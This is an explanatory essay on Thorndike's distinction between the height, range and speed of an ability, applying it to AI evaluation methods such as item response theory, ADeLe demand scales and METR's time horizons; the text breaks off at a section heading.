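# The Height, Range and Speed of an Ability, and How One Test Score Mixes Them

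## Three questions a test can ask about an ability

Two test-takers can differ in an ability such as arithmetic or programming in three ways. Height is the hardest level of task a person or AI system can do to a set standard. Range is the number of tasks they can do at one level of difficulty. Speed is the time they take to do a given task correctly. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike and his colleagues at Teachers College, Columbia University, drew this distinction in the 1920s because intelligence tests then blended all three into a single score. People who test AI systems now face the same problem.

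In testing, a task is any demand whose answer can count as right or wrong, such as adding 8 and 3, supplying the missing word in a sentence, or repairing a fault in a computer program. A test is a collection of tasks that everyone takes under the same conditions. The score is the number that the tester works out from the answers, usually an aggregate score, which is the sum or average of the results of many tasks. How difficult a task is depends on who attempts it. Most eight-year-olds would fail to multiply 17 by 24 in their heads, but far fewer accountants would. Testers therefore measure a task's difficulty by the share of a named group that fails it.

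The standard test in AI research is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A researcher runs a model on the whole set and typically reports the percentage it gets right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists popular benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in mathematics, science, commonsense language puzzles and computer code. According to the paper, AI researchers mostly treat a model's score as if it were the capability itself, so they credit a model that does well on mathematics problems with mathematical reasoning.

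Length has a definite metric, but benchmarks measure abstract qualities only indirectly, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks for construct validity, which is how well a score supports the claim people make from it. According to *The Benchmark Trap*'s account of that review, more than half of the benchmarks either relied on a contested definition of the ability being tested or didn't define it.

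That criticism concerns whether a benchmark measures the right ability. Thorndike's complaint applies even when it does. If everyone agrees that a test measures only arithmetic, two people with the same score may still differ in how hard a sum they can do, how many sums of a given difficulty they can do, and how fast they do them.

### The tests of Thorndike's time

Group intelligence testing first reached a mass scale in the United States Army during the First World War. Recruits who could read English took the Army Alpha, which had eight parts and a top score of 212. In the arithmetic part, they had five minutes to solve twenty problems worth one point each. The first problem was to add 60 guns and 5 guns. The last took several steps and involved sending barrels of apples to 37 mess halls. A recruit's arithmetic score depended on how hard a problem he could solve, how many problems of medium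 difficulty he could solve, and how far he got before time ran out.

Men who could not read English took the Army Beta, a test made of pictures, numbers and symbols. *Stephen Jay Gould’s Analysis of the Army Beta Test* (Warne, Burton and colleagues, 2019) re-examines the army's records of it. Between April 1918 and January 1919, 483,469 men took its seven parts, each with a time limit between 1 minute 45 seconds and 3 minutes. In one part, they had two minutes to fill in 90 symbols from a key. Copying a symbol is easy, so scores on that part depended mostly on speed. In another, they counted the cubes in 16 drawings, some with cubes partly or wholly hidden, which is harder at any pace. Examiners added up the points from all seven parts and converted the total to a single letter grade from A to D−.

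The army's psychologists had first tried longer time limits, but literate men then scored too well on the Beta compared with their Alpha scores, and the test did a poor job of telling low scorers apart. It had to become harder, and cutting the time was the easiest way to do that. If difficulty means the share of people who fail an item with all the time they can use, the shorter limit left every drawing and symbol as difficult as before and reduced how many items a man could finish. Warne and colleagues think the change may have improved the test, because later research found mental speed to be an important part of intelligence. They may be right, but speed entered the score as a by-product of making the test harder, in a proportion that nobody had worked out.

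Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues criticized such tests in *The Measurement of Intelligence* (1926, cited by many later writers as 1927). They wrote that scores on the best tests available were "a composite in variable proportions". Person A could outrank person B by doing hard tasks that B failed, by doing more tasks of equal difficulty, or by being faster at tasks both could do.

They found that height, range and speed all affected scores in the tests they examined. The Stanford-Binet, a one-to-one intelligence test, asks three-year-olds "Are you a little boy or a little girl?" and asks fourteen-year-olds for the three main differences between a president and a king. These questions measure height, because credit depends on how hard a question a person can answer. The analogies in the Army Alpha (tiger is to wild as cat is to what?) include many so close in difficulty that only statistics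 could put them in order. Someone who gets some of a dozen equally difficult items right will not necessarily get them all right, so range, the number answered correctly, also matters. Speed can affect the score even when everybody attempts every item, because quick workers have time to go back and correct their answers.

Height, range and speed have unequal claims to a place in the score. Thorndike and colleagues expected psychologists and sensible people generally to accept height, the idea that whoever masters harder tasks is, other things being equal, more intelligent. They expected less agreement about range, the idea that whoever masters more tasks of the same difficulty is more intelligent. They noted that the public and some psychologists firmly objected to giving speed heavy weight. A tester who adds all three together takes a position on each, usually without meaning to.

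### Difficulty, range and speed defined

Range depends on difficulty, so difficulty must be defined first. The definition starts with a group of people roughly ranked by intellect. Thorndike's example is the Athenians of age forty, with Aristotle at the top. Everyone in the group attempts the same task, with enough time that more would not lead to more successes. The fewer people succeed, the harder the task, provided that those who succeed rank higher than those who fail.

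Ample time keeps long tasks from being mistaken for hard ones. Under a tight limit, slow workers fail a long task that they could have finished with more time, which makes the task look harder than it is. The time does not have to be unlimited, however. Thorndike and colleagues imagine leaving children for ten hours with an incomplete sentence about the sun. Once in ten thousand times, a child who had failed for nine hours might succeed in the tenth, but the child's time would be better spent on something else.

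The proviso about who succeeds guards against another error. Suppose a tester asks people who have never learned about exponents for the value of 4 to the power −1. The more intelligent among them would tend to infer that it means 4 − 1 and answer 3, but the correct answer is ¼. If the tester then asks for 4 to the power ½, the same kind of reasoning suggests half of 4, which is 2, the correct answer. Judged by the percentage of correct answers, the first question would look much harder than the second, even though they differ only in whether a sensible guess happens to be correct.

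Two tasks are equally difficult, for a given group and a given time allowance, when equal percentages of the group do them correctly. A sum and an analogy can therefore be equally difficult. Thorndike and colleagues say experiments are needed to find out whether an order of difficulty found in one human group holds in another, or among dogs or chickens. Likewise, if a test's tasks were graded for difficulty on people, the order may be different for an AI system.

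Range is the number of tasks a person can do at one level of difficulty, and relative range is that number as a share of all the tasks at that level. Suppose a tester sets 200 equally difficult history questions, and A answers 20, B 40 and C 60. B has answered twice as many as A, and C leads B by as much as B leads A. Scores of 50, 75 and 100 points on the Army Alpha cannot be compared this way, because some points come from easy items and some from hard ones, and equal gaps in points need not be equal gaps in ability.

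Thorndike's "range" is how many of the tasks at a fixed difficulty someone can do, and those tasks can all come from a single subject. The 200 questions above were all history, and his own examples include procedures in carpentry. A carpenter who has mastered every joint of a certain difficulty has great range at that level, even if he knows nothing else. In ordinary speech, though, wide range means knowing about many subjects, and people who call an AI model "broad" usually mean something similar. A model that can answer one or two easy questions in each of fifty subjects has variety, but its range at any level may be small. Thorndike and colleagues treat subject matter as a separate issue, and observe that the tests of the time favoured words, numbers, shapes and pictures over solid objects and situations involving other people.

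Speed is the time a person needs to produce a given correct answer. The tests in use instead measured the total time people spent on tasks they did correctly, tasks they did wrongly, and tasks they looked at before deciding to skip. Thorndike and colleagues wanted to separate the speed of successes from the speed of failures, with a time for each task done correctly or an average time for each level.

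Number and time already have excellent units. Difficulty, as defined so far, has only an order, so a tester can establish that one task is harder than another but not how much harder. Most of Thorndike's book is about turning that order into amounts.

### A grid of 320 tasks

Under these definitions, measuring a mind fully means listing the tasks, finding the difficulty of each, and recording which ones the person can do and how long each takes. Thorndike and colleagues draw this as a grid with one square per task. Tasks of equal difficulty share a row, and the rows run from the easiest at the bottom to the hardest at the top. Each square contains the time the person took, or is dark if the person cannot do the task. The book prints two such grids, each with 20 rows of 16 tasks, one for a superior intellect and one for an inferior one. The figures in both are invented, with short times near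 the bottom and three-digit times further up.

This smaller grid, also invented, shows how to read such a grid. It has four tasks at each of four levels. Each number is the time in seconds that a person, B, takes to do a task, and a dash marks a task B cannot do.

| Level | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hardest) | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 95 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 40 | 35 | – | 50 |
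| 1 (easiest) | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 |

Reading up the page shows B's height, which is level 2 if the standard is success with half of the tasks at a level. Reading across a row shows B's range at that level, which is four tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and one at level 3. The number inside a square shows B's speed on that task. The total number of solved squares is eight. This total is the area, a fourth quantity that depends on both height and range.

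Nobody could test a person on every task, so a real inventory uses a random sample from each row, or only every second or third row. Even a complete grid would show the order of the rows but not how far apart they are. The step from level 1 to level 2 may be much smaller than the step from level 3 to level 4. Thorndike and colleagues call this the fundamental problem of mental measurement.

### The three theorems

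Thorndike and colleagues give three theorems about what a tester can conclude from comparing two such grids. Each begins with the words "other things being equal".

The first question is about height. If A can do everything B can except one task, but can do a harder task instead, then A has the higher level. In the small grid, suppose A fails the 50-second task at level 2 but solves a second task at level 3. A and B have still solved eight tasks each, so they tie on a simple count, even though A's successes extend higher on the grid.

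By the second theorem, A has greater range than B if A can do everything B can, plus one more task at a level where B already has some success. Suppose A solves all eight of B's tasks and also the one B missed at level 2. A then scores nine, but the extra point doesn't come from harder material.

The third theorem concerns speed. If two people, A and B, can do the same number of tasks at every level but A takes less time over them, A is quicker. Both solve eight tasks, so the difference would show only with a clock or a time limit.

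The opening clause limits each theorem to cases where one thing changes and the rest stays the same. Suppose A solves two more tasks than B at level 3 but three fewer at level 1. No theorem applies, and the grids alone do not determine who has more ability. Real comparisons are usually mixed like this, which is why testers find a single total so tempting.

Thorndike and colleagues considered two shortcuts for measuring the height of an ability and rejected both. One was to compare the average difficulty of the tasks each person can do. Averaging requires measuring difficulty in amounts, which they could not yet do. Even if they could, ten tasks of difficulty 20 might not demand as much intellect as one task of difficulty 200. The other shortcut was to use the hardest task a person can do. This works for the high jump, where anyone who clears six feet can surely clear five feet ten, but intellectual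 tasks are too varied and specialised. A person may solve one hard problem of a familiar kind and fail many easier ones.

Thorndike and colleagues deliberately use a different term in each of the three conclusions: A is "higher", has a "greater range" or is "quicker". They first use "better" in the third theorem, reasonably, because saving time is a good thing. They then replace it with "quicker" to avoid suggesting that speed can be measured in a common unit with height or range. They are willing to call the person who can do one more task at the same level a better or more useful intellect, but they doubt whether "greater" is right, because it seems to imply that a tester could compare extra range with extra height on a single scale. They leave that question open at this point, although they go on to argue that height matters by far the most.

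Later research on testing has mostly worked with two of the three. *Use of Response Time for Measuring Cognitive Ability* (2016), a review by researchers at Educational Testing Service, distinguishes speed, or how quickly someone can solve problems, from level, or how difficult a problem they can solve. Testers usually measure speed with simple timed tasks and level with a power test, which has complex tasks and a generous time limit or none. Neither measures range separately. The score on a power test is usually the number of correct answers, which rises when someone solves harder tasks or more tasks of the same difficulty. Removing the time limit therefore takes speed out of the score but leaves height and range mixed.

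### The case for a mixed score

Near the end of the book, Thorndike and colleagues ask what a score on the Army Alpha or a similar group test would mean if everyone had unlimited time. The score would not measure height, because the number of items between one level and the next is uneven, so a step up in difficulty may bring many points or few. It would not measure range, which needs a separate count at each level. It would not give the area either, since nobody knows what fraction of all possible tasks at each level the test contains. With a time limit, the score can in theory be interpreted only as how people of a certain sort perform on that particular test.

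Thorndike and colleagues still saw some use in tests that mix height, range and speed. People who can do harder tasks also tend to do more tasks and to do them faster, so a blend of the three is a fair indicator of any one of them. The army's time limits were also long enough for most men to do most of what they could have done with no limit. Testing requires money and skilled labour, and a mixed score is cheap to obtain. Thorndike and colleagues allowed that, for each hour spent on testing and scoring, a test that gives liberal credit for speed may reveal more about intellect than a test that gives none. An army that has to sort hundreds of thousands of recruits in a few months can reasonably use such a test. For rigorous measurement, however, they wanted the three kept separate, or combined only if the exact weight of each was known.

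## How height is measured

To measure height, a tester first places tasks on a scale of difficulty, then finds the point where the success rate falls to a set level, usually half. A ruler can measure the difficulty of a high jump, but mental tasks have no such direct measure, so testers have used substitutes, such as the share of people who fail a task, a written description of what it demands, or the time a professional needs to do it. The second step is awkward because the success rate falls gradually as tasks get harder. People and AI systems both miss some easy questions and get some hard ones right.

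### Forty tasks at each level

Thorndike and colleagues dealt with this gradual fading by testing each level of difficulty with what they called a composite, a set of forty short tasks of roughly equal difficulty. Ten were sentences to complete, ten were arithmetic problems, ten tested vocabulary and ten tested the understanding of directions. A person who got at least twenty right passed the level, and the hardest level passed was the person's height.

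A bundle of tasks reduces the effect of luck. Suppose A has a 70 percent chance of success on each task at some level and B has a 30 percent chance. If a single task decides who passes, A fails three times in ten and B passes three times in ten. If passing instead requires twenty right out of forty, and success on one task doesn't affect the others, A fails only about once in 400 attempts and B passes about once in 160.

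Bundles also dilute the effect of whatever else a task depends on. Thorndike and colleagues admitted that no task in any existing test depended on intellect alone. A question about rigging favours sailors, for instance, and a sum about compound interest favours bank clerks. Such advantages tend to cancel out over forty tasks, as long as they vary from task to task. Vocabulary questions alone would penalise someone who had learned English late, however many the tester used, which is a good reason to mix four kinds of task.

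Counting successes at one level serves here to locate a person's height, though it resembles measuring range. Thorndike and colleagues note that a test with ten tasks at each of ten levels places a person much more exactly than a test with one task at each. The pass mark is a convention, and they mention 60 and 90 percent as alternatives to 50. A stricter mark lowers everyone's measured height, so a figure for height means little unless the pass mark is given.

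### From an order to a scale

The share of people who fail each composite ranks the composites by difficulty but does not show how far apart they are. One way to estimate the distances is to ask teachers and psychologists which of two tasks is harder, and to treat two differences in difficulty as equal if the same share of judges notice them.

Another way starts from the percentage of a group who solve each task and an assumption about how ability is spread over the group. Thorndike and colleagues imagine 10,000 people whose levels are known. The top 200 stand at least ten steps above the bottom level, and the next 500 stand nine steps above it. A task that 700 solve must then require a level nine steps above the bottom, and a task that only 200 solve must require ten or more. In practice nobody knows the levels beforehand, so the distances are only as accurate as the assumed spread.

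Thorndike and colleagues also tried to check the distances between levels by using the variation in a single person's performance. An adult who takes a hundred examinations might reach one level in 27 of them, the next level in 50 and the one above that in 23. If the person's good and bad days follow a known pattern, the distances can be calculated from these counts. From their studies of repeated tests, Thorndike and colleagues concluded that good days are about as common as bad ones and raise performance about as much as bad days lower it.

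*On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off* (Tijmstra and Bolsinova, 2018) reports that in 1937 the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone defined a person's ability as the level of difficulty at which, with infinite time, that person has an even chance of success. This definition puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, so a tester can place a person above one task and below another. Assuming infinite time keeps speed out of the definition. Testers can allow less time in practice, because Tijmstra and Bolsinova expect accuracy to level off once people work slowly enough.

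Item response theory, a family of models that predict success from ability and difficulty, puts Thurstone's idea into a formula:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a given person solves a given task. θ (theta) is the person's ability, and b is the task's difficulty. The number a sets how steeply P falls as tasks get harder, and exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

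If a person has ability 1.5 and a is 1, then on a task of difficulty 0.5, θ − b is 1 and P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. On a task of difficulty 3.5, θ − b is −2 and P = 1/(1 + exp(2)), or 0.12. On a task of difficulty 1.5, θ − b is 0 and P is exactly one half, whatever the value of a. The person's θ is therefore the height that Thurstone defined.

Testers start with only a table of right and wrong answers, and a computer searches for the abilities (θ) and difficulties (b) that make those answers most probable. Not everyone has to answer the same questions, so the method can compare a child who took an easy test with one who took a hard test, provided enough questions or test-takers link the two tests.

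The resulting numbers have no natural zero or unit. If someone adds 10 to every ability and every difficulty, the differences and probabilities stay the same. An ability of 1.5 has meaning only relative to these tasks and these other people. Two current methods for AI systems are attempts to fix the scale to something outside the test. ADeLe uses written descriptions of what a task demands, and the research organisation METR uses hours of human work.

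### Difficulty by written description

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", has 18 scales of demand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe it in the 2025 preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs.

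Each scale has a rubric, a written guide that describes levels from 0 up to "5 or above" and gives three example questions for each level. A question can rate high on one scale and zero on another. In one puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. Zhou and colleagues suggest this puzzle may be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for reasoning about quantities.

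OpenAI's model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings, because human raters would have been too expensive. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample and then worked out a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at 0.86 on average, where 1 would mean both ranked the questions in the same order.

To find a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues sort the questions by their level on that scale and drop any question with a higher level on another scale. Otherwise a model might fail a question with easy chemistry because its logic is difficult. They plot the share of questions the model solves at each level, fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and find the level where the curve crosses 50 percent. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct on knowledge of natural science, that level was 4.3.

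Llama got 62 percent of the natural-science questions right, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that if each of the 699 level-5 questions were copied five hundred times, the average would drop below 40 percent. The share that Llama solves at level 5 and the 4.3 would not change. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) argue that a score can count as a capability only if the tasks behind it have stated demands or difficulties. By that standard, the radar charts of "capabilities" in AI reports often show only average scores.

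The method also uses only the model's own answers and the ratings. Under item response theory, by contrast, adding new AI systems to the data can change the estimates for the old ones. This matters little for schoolchildren, who are much the same from year to year, but it matters a lot for AI systems, whose makers replace them every few months.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, a standard statistical predictor, on the 18 demand levels and a number for how hard a question is to guess. They scored the predictor by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model solved than to one the model failed. Coin-flipping would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

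The forests averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks. The predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about two percentage points for new tasks and four for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text matched the forests on familiar tasks, but reached only 0.79 on new tasks and did much worse on new benchmarks.

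These results are good evidence for the difficulty ratings but weaker evidence for the ability levels, because the random forests don't use the 50 percent crossing points. Each forest is trained on one model's results on thousands of rated questions, and can pick up combinations of demands that 18 separate abilities leave out. Zhou and colleagues also built simpler predictors from the gap between ability and demand, but the main figures come from the forests.

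### Difficulty by human working time

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses a unit that needs no rubric. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated probability. A system with a 50 percent horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The two hours measure the person's working time, not the system's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

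In the first half of 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR timed them. Professionals usually made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours would average to two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate. The AI system being tested then tries each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

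METR fits a curve to each system's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the probability that the system completes a task that takes people t minutes. The left side is the log-odds, which is zero when p is one half and rises with p. A higher α (alpha) raises the probability of success at every task length, and the log-odds fall by β (beta) each time the task length doubles. This is the item response formula again, with log₂(t) as the difficulty b, β as the steepness a, and α/β as the ability θ. The 50 percent horizon is the t at which the right side equals zero, which is 2 to the power α/β.

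OpenAI's GPT-5 shows how much the standard matters. METR put its 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results, gives its 80 percent horizon as 25 minutes. These figures imply that the log-odds of success fell by about 0.56 with each doubling of task length. On a task twice as long as its 50 percent horizon, GPT-5 would succeed about 36 percent of the time. At a standard of 99 percent, the same curve would give a horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result.

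The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives figures for two of Anthropic's Claude models from the period in between.

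| AI system | 50 percent time horizon | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about one working week | Faisal |

METR changed its set of tasks over time, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The hours are how long the tasks take people new to the project, such as freelancers. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

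### Hard for whom?

Since difficulty depends on the group, Thorndike and colleagues asked whether tasks would have the same order and spacing of difficulty for the brightest tenth of twelve-year-olds as for the dullest tenth. They wrote that a tester could define "difficulty in general" over all people or even all animals, but that this measure would be of little use if the groups ranked the tasks very differently.

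METR's scale is based on how long tasks take human professionals, but METR uses it to measure AI systems. To test how well the scale transfers, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for AI, then compared that difficulty with the human time. Over most of the range, difficulty for AI rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's formula assumes, but it hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes.

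Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor therefore need not mean the same gain in ability. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line with a curve that could bend, and their predictions for tasks left out of the fitting improved on all twelve measures they tried. For some systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95 percent confidence interval.

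Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI system an ability score with no human unit attached. After rescaling, these scores almost coincide with METR's horizons, and match them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons do. METR's numbers may therefore track the ability of AI systems well even where they misstate the length of task a system can handle. The weaker part is the conversion into minutes, which makes the chart easy to understand.

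Tasks that take people equally long can also differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If those tasks had been equally hard for GPT-5, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Human time can be an even weaker guide to difficulty outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that it was a poor guide to what AI systems could do in video understanding.

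ADeLe has a similar problem, since its rubrics are based on human ideas of what makes a question demanding. Zhou and colleagues start by observing that language models can solve very hard college mathematics and still make mistakes in basic arithmetic. Their predictions are the best available test of whether the rubrics suit AI systems anyway. The predictions scored 0.81 and 0.75 on unfamiliar material, which means that the human descriptions capture much of what makes a question hard for a model but still miss a good deal.

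### Long tasks and hard tasks

Thorndike and colleagues, whose main worry was tight time limits, complained that "sometimes tasks are called hard which really are only long". The complaint seems to apply to a time horizon, which measures difficulty by length. METR limits how long an AI system may run and how much text it may process, but it checks whether the system had enough room to work, so the more serious question is whether a long task requires anything that a short one doesn't.

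If an AI system gets each small step of a task right 99 percent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it has about a 90 percent chance of completing 10 steps and a 50 percent chance of completing 69. Halving the error rate to 0.5 percent per step lets it complete 138 steps with the same 50 percent chance. This doubles the system's horizon without enabling it to do any single step that it couldn't do before.

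Zhou and colleagues call this padding "amalgamation" and warn that it makes abilities look lower than they are. Their example is an exercise of ten simple additions that counts as correct only if all ten answers are right. It is harder to pass than one addition but demands no more reasoning about quantities. ADeLe therefore rates the time a person needs on a separate volume scale, whereas the other method uses that time as its whole measure of difficulty.

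For METR, a task has to be a coherent unit of work that can't easily be split up. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. It would also count a search through ten million words for a few facts as a short task done many times. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

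Thorndike and colleagues made a similar distinction using arithmetic. Getting both 8 + 3 and 11 + 7 right is a task made of two smaller ones. Adding up a column of figures also involves a series of simple additions, but the person has to know the procedure, keep a running total in mind, and add each number on the page to it. METR's debugging task resembles column addition because its length adds demands that none of its parts has, such as keeping track of earlier attempts and noticing when an early assumption was wrong.

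METR's rule therefore excludes the crudest kind of padding, but it cannot show how much of a ten-hour task's difficulty comes from those extra demands and how much from having more chances to make a mistake. The data only partly resolve this. Over most of METR's range, longer tasks are harder for AI systems, so length is a usable sign of difficulty there. Between 2 and 30 minutes, Thorndike's complaint holds, because the longer tasks take more time but are hardly more difficult.

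The opposite error is also possible, because METR averages only the successful human times. Suppose two tasks each take an hour for the people who solve them, but nine engineers in ten solve the first and only three in ten solve the second. METR's scale gives both the same length. The second is much harder by Thorndike's definition, in which a task is harder if fewer people can do it. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

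### When the hard tasks run out

A test can locate the point of 50 percent success only if it has enough tasks that are easier than that point and enough that are harder. When a system solves nearly every task, that point lies at or beyond the difficulty of the hardest tasks, and the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

By early 2026 this had happened to METR. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra advised against taking the 12 literally. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more; the other times were estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had a smaller effect on older ones. In May, METR added a notice that figures above 16 hours were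 unreliable with its existing tasks.

The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that if all the human times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 hours or 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which might affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias.

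ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but its hardest questions are at level 5. OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the 15 models tested, got 84 percent of all the questions right and still solved a fair share at level 5. To make the fitted curves come down, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume no success, and give it half the total weight in the fit. An ability above 5 therefore depends partly on an assumption about questions that nobody has written. Stronger models have come out since, and their curves on the original questions would depend even more on that assumption.

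The obvious remedy is to write harder tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. Timing such tasks means paying professionals for days or weeks of work per attempt, so estimates are likely to replace measurements increasingly often. Nguyen and Fithian add that the relationship between human time and difficulty for AI could flatten again, or steepen, for tasks longer than those they studied.

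METR also added tasks that no program can mark. In one, AI systems had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers judged none of the designs useful. For a task like this, a tester must decide both how long a person would need and how good a design must be to count as a success, and a stricter judge will find a lower height.

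## How range is measured

To measure range, a tester counts successes on a sample of tasks at one level of difficulty and scales up the result. Thorndike and colleagues describe a person who takes ten of their forty-task bundles, all equally difficult, and passes seven of them by getting at least twenty tasks right in each. If those ten bundles are typical of their level, the person would pass about 70 percent of all bundles at that level. That would be about 140 bundles if there are 200, or 42,000 if there are 60,000.

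A test can estimate the share of tasks someone can do at each level, but the total they can do also depends on how many tasks exist at that level, and test results don't show that number. Suppose a test has forty tasks from an easier level that contains one million tasks, and forty from a harder level that contains three million. Someone who gets half of each sample right can probably do 500,000 tasks at the easier level and 1.5 million at the harder one.

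Measured range also depends on whether the tester counts bundles or single tasks. Passing a bundle takes 20 right answers, so someone who gets 19 right in every bundle passes none of them, but would pass them all with one more right answer in each. People therefore pass nearly all the bundles below their height and almost none above it, so range counted in bundles adds little to what height already shows. In one group that Thorndike and colleagues tested, only four of the 103 people who failed a certain bundle passed the next harder one.

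Results on single tasks show differences that are lost when tasks are bundled. In this invented example from the book, A and B try forty tasks at each of seven levels, and the table shows how many each gets right.

| Level | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Q (hardest) | 6 | 0 |
| P | 11 | 6 |
| O | 17 | 18 |
| N | 20 | 20 |
| M | 29 | 27 |
| L | 36 | 28 |
| K (easiest) | 39 | 30 |

A and B have the same height, level N, where each gets half of the tasks right. A has the greater range at every level except N and O. If the forty tasks at level K come from a stock of 10,000 tasks, A can probably do about 9,750 of the stock and B about 7,500.

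### When two tasks count as one

These totals assume that someone can count the tasks in the stock. To show why that is hard, Thorndike and colleagues list fourteen arithmetic problems for a tester to read aloud. In each of the first seven, the test-taker has to add 3 to 5. The first two are about how old a 5-year-old will be in three years, first John and then Tom. In the third and fourth, John is 5 and another boy is three years older, first Tom and then Will. In the fifth and sixth, John has 5 cents and gets 3 more, first from his father and then from his mother. The seventh is the sum of five dollars and three dollars. The other seven repeat these with 6 in place of 5.

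They write that no competent psychologist would count these as fourteen different tasks, but they don't say what the right number is. Changing John to Tom usually makes no difference. But if a boy called Tom, whom everyone knows to be ten, is in the room, the test-taker has to ignore him and think about the Tom in the problem. The name "Sneezer Snoop Squibb" could also distract a child from the numbers.

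Thorndike and colleagues judge whether tasks differ by looking at who can do them, because the wording of a problem is a poor guide to what it demands. An extra comma can change how a reader has to think about a sentence, but anyone competent at algebra faces the same task in solving 2x² + x = 21 for x and 2y² + y = 21 for y. If a person can do one task and not another, the tasks are different for that person. Two tasks are completely alike only if everybody who can do one can do the other.

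For a group, the difference becomes a matter of degree. Suppose 50 people out of 100 can do each of two tasks. If the same 50 can do both, the results don't distinguish the tasks. If only 30 can do both, then 20 can do just the first, 20 can do just the second, and the correlation between success on the two is only 0.2. A tester has to choose how low the correlation must be before the tasks count as two, or give partial credit for partly different tasks. The cut-off is a convention, like the 50 percent pass mark for height.

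This method works only if a failure means that the person can't do the task. Someone who makes random slips may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and the method would then count one question as two tasks. The method also fails for bundles of questions. Scores on two bundles of forty questions may correlate highly even if the bundles have no question in common, because each total mostly reflects the ability that all the questions share.

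Even with a cut-off, it isn't always obvious how many tasks to count. If a task requires doing two smaller tasks correctly, a tester could count two tasks or three. People also keep inventing new tasks, and Thorndike and colleagues compare counting them to listing every animal species while new ones come into existence. For many purposes, however, relative numbers are enough. A tester who knows that each level has three times as many tasks as the one below can work out what percentage of A's area B has, without knowing how many tasks there are. Errors that affect every level equally then cancel out.

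### How the number of hard tasks affects area

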